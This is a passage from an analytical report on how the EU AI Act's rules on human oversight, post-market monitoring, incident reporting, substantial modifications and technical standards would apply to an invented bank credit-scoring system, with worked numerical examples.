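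Kaya and Bogers (2026), who study hiring, note that few experiments have compared the fairness of human, AI and AI-assisted decisions. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary by the Joint Research Centre's own policy unit, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

### Too much trust and too little

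In the conference paper, Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their participants showed algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a system's advice, rather than automation bias. Article 14(4) mentions only over-reliance. A provider that designs its safeguards only against over-reliance could still leave the bank with loan officers who ignore good advice.

Other experiments have found the over-reliance that the Act warns about. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites 1999 work by Skitka and colleagues, in which people doing flight tasks followed automated recommendations they wouldn't have made themselves and cross-checked less when the automation was present. It also describes a 2020 experiment in which dermatologists became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer.

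*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which 40 clinicians looked for a torn knee ligament in MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. This is a share of the errors, not of all diagnoses, so it doesn't show that the clinicians would have done better without the AI.

These results are compatible with the Joint Research Centre's. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. Both tendencies arise because people find it hard to tell good advice from bad, so telling loan officers to trust the system less will make them reject more of its correct answers as well as more of its mistakes.

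The way people use a system can also change over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes research by Stevenson (2018), who found that judges in Kentucky adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their earlier habits. If loan officers did the same, the bank's decisions would change even though the credit-scoring system did not. Article 15 would not cover this, because it concerns only the system's performance.

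*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) warns that people who nominally supervise a system may also become less able to check it over the years. It recommends that hospitals keep training pathologists to read tissue samples themselves, even as AI handles more of them. For the same reason, a bank that uses loan officers as its fallback needs them to keep assessing some applications without a score.

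The paper also proposes showing confidence levels, giving explanations that people have to evaluate, and requiring them to document each confirmation. These measures are sensible, but the Joint Research Centre's participants had detailed grades for each applicant and still made poor use of the advice. A compulsory confirmation can also become a formality. The bank would have to test whether the measures improve its officers' decisions.

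### Why case reviews miss a decline

Suppose the credit-scoring model's recall falls from 70% to 65%, and a loan officer handles 200 applications a month. About 10 of those applicants would default. The model used to miss an average of 3 of them and now misses 3.5, so the officer receives one more missed defaulter every two months. That person looks like any other applicant with a good score, and the default may come a year later.

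A careful officer is no more likely than a less careful one to notice a lower recall, because it shows only across thousands of decisions. In any single file, the score and its explanation are plausible. Officers can notice problems that are visible in a file, such as a blank income field or an impossible age.

Officers who don't notice the decline could still compensate for it by catching more defaulters themselves, but they would have to look among the applicants that the model passed. Reviewing only the flagged applications can't make up for the decline, because recall stays at 65% if officers refuse them all and falls further if they approve some.

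Among 20,000 applicants, the model now passes 17,650, of whom 350 will default. To bring recall back to 70%, the officers have to find 50 of them, or one in seven. If they refuse a share $a$ of the defaulters in this group and a share $b$ of the good borrowers, the number of good borrowers they turn away for each defaulter they catch is

$$\frac{17{,}300\,b}{350\,a} \approx 49\,\frac{b}{a}.$$

Finding one defaulter in seven while wrongly refusing only 1% of good borrowers would take excellent judgement, and they would still turn away 173 good borrowers to catch 50 defaulters. If they did no better than chance, like the professionals in the experiment, they would have to refuse a seventh of everyone, including about 2,470 good borrowers, to catch the same 50.

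The Act doesn't allow human oversight to replace stable performance. Under Article 14(2), oversight deals "in particular" with risks that persist after the provider has applied the other requirements, so the system must meet Article 15 without relying on oversight. The Commission's draft guidelines on classification also treat oversight as a condition of complying with the high-risk rules, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High-Risk AI Systems*.

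Overseers could detect a decline if they had figures for many cases at once:

- the default rate among accepted borrowers, next to the 1.7% from the test
- the share of applicants that the model flags, next to the tested 12%
- the default rate among a random sample of flagged applicants who received loans, next to the tested 29%
- the number of overrides and how those loans turned out.

The last figure needs a benchmark. In the test, 71% of flagged borrowers repaid, so an officer who approved flagged applicants at random would be right 71% of the time. Without that comparison, the officer could easily take a high figure as proof of good judgement when it may only reflect how often the model's flags are wrong.

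Gaudeul and colleagues similarly recommend giving decision-makers data on their own performance and biases, reviewing their overrides, and checking the results of AI-assisted decisions as well as the AI itself. In the bank, these figures should also go to someone with the authority to suspend the system, because a loan officer who learns that recall has fallen can do little about it when deciding individual applications.

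### Contesting decisions and answering for them

Human oversight has purposes besides preventing errors. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) accepts that people often oversee AI systems poorly, but argues that their involvement can promote dignity, legitimacy and accountability. *Better Together*, an article on oversight and fairness in the Act, likewise treats fairness as including accountability and empathy as well as the absence of bias.

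This is a good reply when an applicant can add something that the data leave out. Suppose the system refuses a woman because her income halved last year, when she was on parental leave. She can explain this to a loan officer, who can look at her new payslips and reverse the refusal. This helps her even if human review doesn't improve the bank's average results. HIIG, a German research institute that has studied credit lending, also considers human judgement indispensable in ambiguous cases. The bank could make better use of its officers by sending them borderline applications and complaints instead of asking them to glance at every score.

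The argument from responsibility is weaker. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says meaningful human control requires that the system respond to human reasons and that its behaviour be traceable to a person who understood it and could influence it. A loan officer who ignores a payslip meets the second condition, but one who approves loans using a model whose recall has dropped does not, because nobody in that position could have known about the drop.

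*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* points out that the Act doesn't settle how people share responsibility for decisions made jointly with AI. If the bank names its loan officers as the overseers but shows them only individual applications, they may get the blame for a decline in the system's performance that only their managers or the software company could have discovered. People are also more likely to trust an AI system if they know that a person is involved, according to *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*. They may do so even if that person can't tell that the system has got worse.

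## Monitoring and updating a system in use

A loan officer who decides one application at a time can't see that a model is getting worse, so someone has to analyse many cases together. The Act gives most of this work to the provider, which in the illustration is still the software company that licenses the credit-scoring system to the bank. The company must collect data on the system's performance, correct the system if it stops complying, and report serious incidents. Each time it releases an update, it must also check whether the system needs a new conformity assessment.

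### Logs and the monitoring plan

Monitoring starts with the logs that Article 12 requires the system to be able to record. A useful entry for a credit scorer would contain the model version, the applicant's data, the score, the cut-off and the loan officer's decision. Once the borrowers had repaid or defaulted, the bank could match these outcomes to the entries and see how well each version had predicted them. Without the version number, nobody could tell whether worse predictions came from an update or from a bad year for borrowers.

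Under Articles 19 and 26(6), the provider and the deployer each keep the logs they control. If the system runs on the bank's servers, the company may have no logs. Article 72 still requires it to collect performance data, which "may be provided by deployers", but Article 26(5) requires the bank to inform the company only "where relevant". The company should therefore make sure its contract with the bank entitles it to the data it needs.

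The retention periods also differ. Article 18 requires the company to keep the technical documentation for 10 years after release, while the minimum for logs is six months. An authority that investigated in the third year might have every test report but no logs showing how the system had treated applicants.

Article 72 requires the company to collect and analyse data "actively and systematically" throughout the system's lifetime, so it can't wait for complaints. The data must let the company evaluate whether the system still meets all the high-risk requirements. Where relevant, the analysis must also cover interaction with other AI systems. For example, the bank might install an AI fraud detector that rejects some applications before they reach the credit scorer. If many of those applicants would have defaulted, the scorer's precision will fall even though nobody has changed it.

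The company must set out its approach in a post-market monitoring plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows that the Commission originally had to adopt a binding template and a list of required elements by 2 February 2026. The 2026 amendment replaced this with a duty to adopt guidance, including a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for credit scoring begin. The Commission presented the change as offering more flexibility when it proposed the amendment, but a provider can no longer point to an official list to prove that its plan is complete.

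Under Article 17(4), a bank that builds its own system fulfils most of the AI Act's quality management duties by following the governance rules in financial services law. It must still organise risk management, post-market monitoring and incident reporting as the Act requires, but it can include the monitoring in its existing procedures if these protect people equally well.

### The deployer's part

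Article 26(5) requires the bank, as deployer, to monitor the system on the basis of the instructions for use. If the instructions are vague, the bank has to decide for itself what to check.

If the bank has reason to think that the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, even when used as instructed, it must suspend the system and, without undue delay, inform the company or the distributor and the market surveillance authority. The Act takes its definition of such a risk from the EU's Market Surveillance Regulation, (EU) 2019/1020. The definition covers potential harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's intended purpose. The errors the company declared in the instructions would not normally meet it.

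Article 26(5) also treats a financial institution as fulfilling the "monitoring obligation" if it follows the governance rules in financial services law. This probably doesn't remove the duty to suspend a risky system, because the exception mentions only monitoring, even though both duties are in the same subparagraph. Banking rules mainly protect the bank's soundness, so they are a poor substitute for a duty that protects applicants.

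### Which declines trigger a duty

Under Article 20(1), a provider that considers, or has reason to consider, that its system doesn't comply with the Act must immediately bring it into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it. It must also inform its deployers. Because having reason to consider the system non-compliant is enough to trigger these duties, a provider can't plead ignorance of a problem that is evident from its own monitoring data.

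The trigger is non-compliance, not decline as such. The table applies this to invented changes in the credit-scoring system, whose declared recall is 70%.

| What happens | Likely consequence |
|---|---|
| Monthly recall varies between 66% and 74% by chance | The company analyses the figures but need not correct anything |
| Recall settles at 62% | The company must take corrective action (Article 20(1)), at least if the declared level is binding |
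| The model flags 20% of borrowers who repay, not 8.9% | The company must take corrective action. The bank may also have to suspend the system (Article 26(5)) |
| The model begins to discriminate unlawfully against women | The company must report a serious incident (Article 73) |
| Loan officers stop checking the scores | The bank must restore proper oversight (Article 26(2)), but the system still complies |

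A fall in recall mostly costs the bank money, so the bank has little reason to suspend the system to protect fundamental rights. Suspension is debatable even if the model wrongly flags more applicants, because the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights contains no right to a loan. The best argument for suspension comes from recital 58 of the Act, which links credit scores to people's access to essential services such as housing and electricity.

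When recall settles at 62%, the company might want to rewrite the instructions instead of repairing the model. For new customers, a declared level of 62% would be honest, and it would be lawful if that level were appropriate for such loans. But the change does little for the bank, which chose the system because of the old figure. The requirement of consistent performance would mean very little if a provider could meet it after every decline by lowering the declared level.

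If the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 20(2) also requires the company to investigate the causes and inform the authorities. If an authority evaluates such a system and finds that it doesn't comply, it can give the company at most 15 working days to correct or withdraw it. That is barely enough time to retrain and retest a credit model, so the company would probably have to disable it or restore an earlier version. Under Article 82, the authority can also demand measures for a system that meets every requirement but still presents a risk.

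### Serious incidents

A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the harms listed in Article 3(49). The provider must report it as soon as it has established a causal link with the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The Act also sets outer limits:

- 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
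- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for other serious incidents, such as serious harm to health, property or the environment.

For credit scoring, the relevant harm is a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, such as the ban on sex discrimination in access to services. The 15-day limit applies unless the infringement is widespread. Article 3(49) describes the other harms as "serious" but not this one. On a literal reading, a single discriminatory refusal could therefore be a serious incident, while a large fall in accuracy that affected everyone equally might not be.

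The 15-day limit for reporting an incident can start when either the provider or the deployer becomes aware of it. If a bank using the system took 12 days to tell the provider, the provider could have only three left. Article 26(5) is meant to prevent this by requiring the bank to inform the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

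After reporting, the company must investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule can conflict with the company's wish to repair the system at once. A sensible company would save a copy of the model, its settings and its logs before changing anything.

The Act required the European Commission to publish guidance on incident reporting by 2 August 2025. Later that year, the Commission still listed this guidance as under preparation in its proposal for the amendment.

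### When an update is a substantial modification

Under Article 3(23), a change after release is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements. A change is also substantial if it alters the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system. Article 43(4) then requires a new conformity assessment, even if only the current deployer uses the system.

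The word "affected" is unclear, but it probably means that the change makes the old evidence of compliance unreliable, so someone has to check again. If it meant that the system no longer complied, the new assessment could only fail. Recital 128 of the Act also supports the first reading because it refers to changes that "may affect" compliance, and on that reading even an improvement can be a substantial modification.

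| Change to the credit-scoring system | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| Clearer labels on the loan officer's screen | Probably not |
| Yearly retraining that the company planned in the initial assessment | No |
| Yearly retraining that it did not plan | Probably, because the old tests concern a different model |
| A new input, such as spending data from bank accounts | Almost certainly, unless planned |
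| A lower cut-off that flags twice as many applicants | Probably, unless planned |
| Use of the score to select tenants | Yes, because the purpose is new |
| Higher unemployment, with the system unchanged | No |

If higher unemployment makes the system less accurate, Articles 20 and 72 require the company to notice the problem and correct it. The correction may be a substantial modification, so a company that wants to react quickly has good reason to plan its corrections before release.

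The Commission intends to clarify the test in guidelines. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* reported in June 2026 that the AI Office was still developing them, along with guidelines on responsibilities in the supply chain. CERRE stresses that AI systems change frequently, so providers may have to apply the test several times a year.

After an update, the bank has its own duty under Article 27(2) to revise its fundamental rights impact assessment if it considers any part of the assessment out of date.

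### A change planned in advance

Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release, and to its performance, do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance, at the initial conformity assessment, and described them in the technical documentation.

It is debatable whether a model that the company retrains once a year "continues to learn". The answer matters less here than for feedback loops, because Article 3(23) already excludes foreseen and planned changes from the definition of substantial modification for every kind of system. But the exception for systems that continue to learn is a good guide to how detailed a plan should be. It covers changes to the system "and its performance", so the plan should specify what the new model must achieve. A plan to "retrain when necessary" is too vague.

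A plan for the credit-scoring system might look like this. It is another invented illustration.

| Item | Sample text |
|---|---|
| Change | Once a year, the company retrains the model. The type of model, the inputs, the cut-off and the intended purpose stay the same. |
| Data | The company uses loans from the past three years for which at least 12 months of repayment records exist, including loans to a random sample of flagged applicants. No borrower appears in both the training and the test data. |
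| Test | The old and new versions score the same 20,000 loans, which neither has used in training. |
| Accuracy limits | The new version flags at least 68% of defaulters and at most 10% of borrowers who repay. The company also reports both figures for the self-employed. |
| Robustness limit | The system still withholds the score if the income figure is missing. |
| Limit on changed decisions | The two versions disagree about no more than 5% of the test loans. |
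| Rollback | If the new version flags less than 9% or more than 15% of applicants in any week, the company restores the old version within one working day and investigates. |
| Outside the plan | A new input, cut-off, type of model or group of borrowers requires a separate assessment. |

The 68% limit is fixed because, if the plan instead allowed each update to lower recall by up to two points, five updates could lower it from 70% to 60%.

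The rollback rule uses the share of applicants flagged, because defaults take too long to appear. If the bank receives 1,000 applications a week and the true share stays at the 12% found in testing, chance alone will trigger the rule only about once every five or six years. The rule can't detect an update that flags the wrong people without changing the share flagged, so the plan also compares the two versions before release. Repayments would eventually reveal such a mistake, but by then the old version may be out of date too.

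### The same accuracy and different decisions

Suppose the company retrains the model and tests both versions on the same 20,000 loans. Each version is correct on 18,000. The new version corrects 600 of the old one's errors but makes 600 new ones.

| | New version correct | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version correct | 17,400 | 600 |
| Old version wrong | 600 | 1,400 |

If $c$ is the number of corrected errors, $m$ the number of new ones and $N$ the number of loans, then

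$$\text{change in share correct} = \frac{c-m}{N} = 0, \qquad \text{share of changed decisions} = \frac{c+m}{N} = \frac{1{,}200}{20{,}000} = 6\%.$$

The share of correct predictions is still 90%, but 1,200 people get a different decision if the bank follows the model. The other metrics can stay the same too. If the 600 corrected errors are 100 missed defaulters and 500 wrongly flagged borrowers, and the 600 new errors divide in the same way, then recall is still 70%, precision is still 29%, and the model still flags 8.9% of borrowers who repay. But 500 of the borrowers it now wrongly flags are people the old version would have passed.

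Hardly any provision of the Act covers this. The system still performs at its declared level, so it performs "consistently" on the most plausible reading of that word. The figures in the instructions for use are still correct. If the company had not planned the retraining, it would probably need a new conformity assessment, but the new version would pass with the same results as the old one. Article 86 also does not require the bank to tell a refused applicant that last month's version would have approved the loan.

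The Act is more useful if the new errors fall mainly on one group. The 20,000 loans include about 1,900 to self-employed people who repaid, and the old version wrongly flagged about 169 of them. If the update clears 100 of these but flags 300 others, the model wrongly flags 369 of the 1,900, or 19% instead of 8.9%. The technical documentation's figures for each group would show this increase, but the overall figures would not. If the group were women, the company would also have to consider whether the model broke discrimination law.

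The sample plan would stop the update because it limits changed decisions to 5%. The Act doesn't require such a limit, but if the plan includes one, an update that exceeds it is no longer a planned change, and the company has to ask whether it is a substantial modification. Unfortunately, this also gives providers a reason to leave the limit out.

### When a supplier changes the model

Suppose the credit-scoring system uses another company's language model to classify applicants' employment contracts, and the supplier replaces that model without telling anyone. Article 3(23) refers to "a change to an AI system" without specifying who makes it. The software company could therefore need a new conformity assessment because of a change it doesn't know about.

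Article 25(4) is meant to prevent this by requiring the company and its supplier to specify in writing the information, technical access and other assistance the company needs to comply fully with the Act. The article doesn't mention notice of updates, but the company can hardly comply with Article 43(4) without such notice. A small software company may lack the bargaining power to get a fixed version of the model or notice of changes from a large AI developer, and the article doesn't describe what happens if the supplier refuses.

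Article 25(4) exempts suppliers of free and open-source components, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. Unannounced changes are less of a problem if a company runs its own copy of such a model, because the copy stays the same until the company replaces it.

The supplier's position is also unclear. Under Article 25(1)(b), any "third-party" that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. Read literally, this could make the supplier responsible for a credit-scoring system it has never heard of. The legislator probably did not intend this, since the supplier changed its own product for all its customers and Article 25(4) treats suppliers as separate from the provider. The more sensible reading is that the software company remains responsible and has to protect itself through its contract with the supplier and its own tests.

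### When a deployer fine-tunes the system

The bank might also train the licensed model further on its own customers' data. If this is a substantial modification and the system remains high-risk, the bank becomes the provider under Article 25(1)(b). It must then carry out the conformity assessment, monitor the system and report serious incidents. The software company is no longer the provider of that system.

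The original provider must still cooperate with the new one. The 2026 amendment made this duty more specific, according to the text that Osborne Clarke reproduces. Where relevant, the original provider must supply sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider targeted access for testing. An original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that customers must not change its system into a high-risk one. That exception doesn't fit a credit scorer, which is already high-risk when the bank receives it.

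The company could keep the responsibility by planning for fine-tuning in its own conformity assessment. It would have to set the permitted data, method and limits, much as in the sample plan. The bank's training would then be a foreseen change, and the company would remain the provider. But it would also be responsible for training done by someone else, so it may prefer to forbid fine-tuning.

Different rules apply if the bank fine-tunes the general-purpose language model inside the system. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat someone who modifies such a model as its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* gives fallback values of a third of $10^{25}$ floating-point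 operations for the most capable models and a third of $10^{23}$ for others. The new provider's duties concern only the modification.

The bank would be far below this. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 50,000 contracts of 2,000 tokens each, that makes

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times 10^{8} = 4.8 \times 10^{18}$$

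operations, or roughly a seven-thousandth of the lower fallback value. The Commission expects few companies to reach the threshold at present, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* notes.

The test for high-risk systems has no such threshold. A brief round of fine-tuning could change how the language model classifies thousands of contracts, and so change the accuracy of the credit scores. The bank could then become the provider of the high-risk system without becoming the provider of the language model.

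### When software swaps models automatically

Some systems could change models without anyone deciding on each change. *Continuous Management of Machine Learning-Based Application Behavior* (Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues, 2023) proposes keeping several trained models ready and replacing the one in use when a non-functional property, such as fairness, gets worse. This is meant to keep the property stable without constant retraining.

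The paper's example is a system that helps courts set bail. For each case, the software creates copies of the defendant's data with every combination of gender and race. It then measures how much the predicted bail varies between the copies. A model passes if the variance is below a fixed threshold.

The software can't afford to test every model on every case, so it treats the choice as a "multi-armed bandit" problem, which takes its name from a gambler choosing among slot machines. It proceeds as follows:

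1. For each case, it draws a random value for every model from a distribution based on the model's passes and failures so far, and tests the model with the highest value.
2. It records whether that model passed, so that models with good results get more tests.
3. It ends the round when further testing would probably make little difference to the choice.
4. It ranks the models by their share of passes and uses the best one in the next round.

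A model with 110 passes and 2 failures, for instance, scores 98%. The software can carry part of these results into the next round, a feature Anisetti and colleagues call memory. With a memory of 10%, the 110 passes count as 11. The software can also replace a model before the round ends if it falls too far behind the best candidate.

The researchers tested the method on records of people awaiting trial in Connecticut. They trained five models of the same simple type, naive Bayes, on different random samples. The models had similar precision and recall. One never came first in the initial comparison, so the researchers dropped it and ran ten experiments with the other four.

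| Memory | Average number of model changes |
|---|---|
| 5% | 34 |
| 10% | 20 |
| 25% | 16 |

More memory therefore made the choice of model more stable, but it also raised an error score that compared the choices with those made without memory. The score was 49% higher at a memory of 25% than at 5%. The ranking at the end of the round confirmed that 89% of early replacements were needed, and in 93% of those the software had picked the right substitute.

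These results are promising, but correctness was measured against the software's own later ranking, so they don't establish how much fairer the bail predictions became. The rule for early replacement also only compares the model in use with the best alternative. If a recession made all the models worse at the same rate, it would not trigger a replacement. A provider would need to add a fixed minimum level of performance, below which the system stops and hands over to people.

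The method lets the bank test fairness on each application immediately, whereas recall takes a year or more to measure. But this fairness test works only if the model's inputs include gender and race. A credit model that used neither would always pass, even if it discriminated indirectly through postcodes.

Automatic swapping between models does not require a new conformity assessment each time if the provider assessed every candidate model and documented the swapping rule in advance, because each swap is then a planned change under Article 3(23). Any of the models may be in use on a given day, so each has to meet Article 15 by itself. The logs should record which model produced each score. The provider's plan would also have to cover any newly trained model added to the pool later.

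The provider would also need a way to freeze the system after a serious incident. Otherwise, an automatic swap could alter it before anyone had informed the authorities, which might make the cause harder to find.

Swapping models can also make individual decisions less stable. If two of the bank's models disagreed about 6% of applicants, as the two versions did in the update example, each swap would change the decisions for those applicants, even if the fairness score stayed the same.

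## Proving compliance while standards are unfinished

The provider of a high-risk AI system has to show that the system meets the Act's requirements before it enters use, and again after a substantial modification. If the bank built its credit-scoring system itself, it is the provider as well as the deployer. No outside body checks the bank's evidence in advance, and the European standards that should set out how much evidence is enough are late.

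### From documentation to declaration

For a credit scorer, the procedure has four steps:

1. The bank writes the technical documentation that Annex IV describes, including its metrics, tests and risk management.
2. It carries out a conformity assessment by "internal control" under Annex VI. It has to verify that its quality management system meets Article 17, that the documentation shows compliance with the high-risk requirements, and that its development process and monitoring match the documentation.
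3. It signs an EU declaration of conformity, in which it takes sole responsibility for the system's compliance, and keeps the declaration for 10 years.
4. It applies the CE marking, the EU's sign that a product meets the rules, and registers the system in the EU database.

The European Union's 2026 amendment requires the Commission to create a simplified documentation form for smaller companies. A company that uses the form still has to demonstrate compliance.

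Some other systems need assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has designated to assess products. Among the Annex III uses, this currently applies only to biometrics.

| System | Who assesses it | Effect of missing standards |
|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring and other Annex III uses except biometrics | The provider | None on the procedure |
| Biometrics | The provider or a notified body, at the provider's choice, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider must use a notified body |
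| Products under Section A of Annex I | Whoever the product's own law requires | The manufacturer can't use a self-assessment option that depends on harmonised standards |

Because of the delay, the maker of a face-recognition system has to pay for an outside assessment. The bank can do its own assessment with or without standards, but without them it has to decide alone what counts as sufficient proof.

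Internal control is quick and cheap, but one organisation sets the thresholds, runs the tests and judges the results, and an authority may not read the file until something has gone wrong. Although Annex VI does not require it, the bank could at least give the review to people who did not build the model, as banking supervisors already expect for internal rating models.

### What a harmonised standard would add

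A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission has requested and whose reference it has published in the Official Journal. Under Article 40, as the Commission restated in its 2025 request for standards, a system that conforms to a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers.

Suppose a cited standard prescribed how to test a model on incomplete data. If the bank followed it, an authority that doubted the system's robustness to incomplete data would have to explain why the standard, or the bank's use of it, was inadequate. The bank would still have to prove accuracy by other means. Standards are voluntary, so the bank could use a different test and justify that choice.

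A finished standard creates a presumption of conformity only once the Commission publishes its reference in the Official Journal. Until then, it has the same legal status under the Act as any other technical document.

### Where the standards stand

In 2023 the Commission asked two private organisations, CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC, for standards on the high-risk requirements. The request, M/593, set a deadline of 30 April 2025, which their joint committee, JTC 21, missed by a wide margin. In April 2025 the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) still expected the drafts to enter public consultation over the summer and warned of delays in its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 8* (2025).

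The drafts also had quality problems. About a dozen European Commission officials had reviewed all of them in February 2025. In a 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, the Commission said the main faults they found concerned how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

In 2025 the Commission replaced its request with one adapted to the final Act. That September, the technical board of CEN and CENELEC postponed all new AI proposals not directly linked to the request, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025). To speed up the work, the two organisations adopted further measures in October, which CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls exceptional and temporary.

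The table combines three records from national standards bodies: the Luxembourg list *AI Act and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026), *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (Danish Standards, 2026), and the project pages of the German institute DIN.

| Subject | Document | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published by July 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Public consultation until 30 July 2026 |
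| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Public consultation until 30 July 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Public consultation until 20 August 2026 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | Draft |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | Under development in July 2026 |
| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4 | Separate project since 4 August 2026 |
| Robustness | prEN 18229-5 | Separate project since 4 August 2026 |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Consultation expected in September 2026 |
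| Data quality | prEN 18284 | Consultation expected in September 2026 |

The numbering of the draft standards for Article 15 has changed, which can mislead anyone looking for them. Until 2026, a single draft, prEN 18229-2, covered both accuracy and robustness. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a record from the Serbian standards institute, shows a comment stage on that draft closing in January. The committee has since given the number to transparency. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists accuracy as a new Part 4, and DIN lists robustness as Part 5.

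Older documents still use the previous numbers. The robustness guide from the Spanish supervisor AESIA refers readers to Part 2. One DIN catalogue entry combines the old title, "Accuracy and robustness", with an abstract about transparency. A bank that organised its evidence by the old draft's clause numbers would now have to rearrange it, so it is safer to organise evidence by the articles of the Act.

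In February 2026 the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had not yet cited any standard for the Act. In July, Danish Standards reported that the Commission's approval was still pending. The first standard to appear, on quality management, covers how a provider organises its work, so even if the Commission cites it, a provider will gain no presumption that its system is accurate, robust or consistent.

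The bank can't count on a standard for Article 15 by December 2027. The quality management draft was about to enter public consultation in late October 2025 and had been published by July 2026, roughly nine months later. At that pace, the accuracy and robustness drafts would have to enter consultation by about March 2027 to be published before the high-risk duties begin. The Commission would then need time to assess and cite them.

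### What the drafts are likely to settle

According to the abstract in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the accuracy draft contains terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance that apply across sectors. DIN's abstract of the earlier joint draft describes "high-level horizontal requirements" and a method for adapting them to particular applications. Neither abstract gives a minimum level, specifies a metric or mentions consistent performance over time.

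The bank should therefore expect a procedure for choosing metrics and limits, but probably not a specific recall figure for a credit scorer. The cybersecurity draft may be more concrete. The abstract in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* refers to "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves a security goal.

Under the Commission's checklist for reviewing standards, a standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible and objectively verifiable. It should address the product and its properties, not the company's competence or resources, and it should not interpret the legal requirements.

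These criteria can conflict. The Commission may find that an accuracy standard leaves too much room for arbitrary choice if it lets each provider choose its own threshold. But it may object that the committee has interpreted the law if the standard defines "consistently" in Article 15(1). The committee could avoid both problems by prescribing how to measure performance over time, such as how often to test and how to report margins of error, without declaring which result is lawful.

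The checklist also restores some of the reproducibility that the Act's drafters dropped, because a provider that follows a cited standard will probably have to run tests that others could repeat.

### Benchmarks, common specifications and guidelines

Article 15(2) of the Act requires the Commission, together with stakeholders such as metrology and benchmarking authorities, to "encourage, as appropriate, the development of benchmarks and measurement methodologies" for accuracy and robustness. It sets no deadline and doesn't require that any benchmarks be produced, though Tamponi and colleagues take it to indicate that the Commission is working with stakeholders to develop them.

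A benchmark is a shared set of test cases with a common scoring method. A credit-scoring benchmark would let the bank compare its model with others on the same loans, which would be useful evidence of the state of the art. It would not determine how good a model has to be, and like any test on old loans, it would be a poor test of consistency.

Common specifications would help the bank more. Under Article 41, the Commission can write these technical rules itself if the standards bodies miss their deadline or deliver inadequate work, and no suitable standard has been cited or is likely to be within a reasonable period. Common specifications create the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard, but a provider that departs from them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent.

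The Commission replied to the Ombudsman that it was not planning any common specifications at that stage. It preferred to support the committee's work, and said it could issue guidance to fill the gaps. It would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory. This keeps experts in charge of technical detail, but it leaves the bank with no route to a presumption of conformity if the standards are merely late.

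A broader reform of standard-setting may come too late for the bank. In October 2026 the Commission proposed clearer deadlines for the standards it requests and clearer rules on using common specifications as a fallback, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The proposal would also let companies use interim results to support conformity. The Commission hopes to cut the average time for a standard from six years to four, but four years would still be too long for projects that began in August 2026.

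Guidelines are the most likely help before the deadline. Article 96 requires the Commission to issue them on Articles 8 to 15 but sets no date. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) treats them as future work. The only guidelines on these requirements that have a fixed date, 1 August 2027, cover how to combine the Act with the EU's product-safety laws, so they don't help a bank. Guidelines create no presumption of conformity, but member states must take them into account when setting their rules on penalties, so a provider that followed them would have a good argument against a fine.

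### Building the file now

Under Annex IV, a provider that has applied no harmonised standards must describe in detail the solutions it adopted to meet the requirements and list any other standards and technical specifications it used, so the bank in effect has to write its own argument for compliance.

The argument should start from the risk assessment. For each risk, the bank needs a limit, a reason for the limit based on the state of the art, a test and a result. The invented entry below uses the missing-income test from earlier.

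| Part of the argument | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | The credit register fails, and the model misses defaulters whose income is unknown |
| Limit | Recall falls by no more than 4 points. The head of credit risk approved this on 1 March 2027 |
| Reason | The old scorecard lost 4 points in the same test, and checking for a blank field is common practice |
| Test, 8 March 2027 | The team deleted the income from a random tenth of 20,000 past loans |
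| Result | Recall fell by 6 points, so version 1 failed |
| Change | Version 2 withholds the score and sends the application to a loan officer |
| New test, 5 April 2027 | With the officers' decisions included, recall fell by 2 points |
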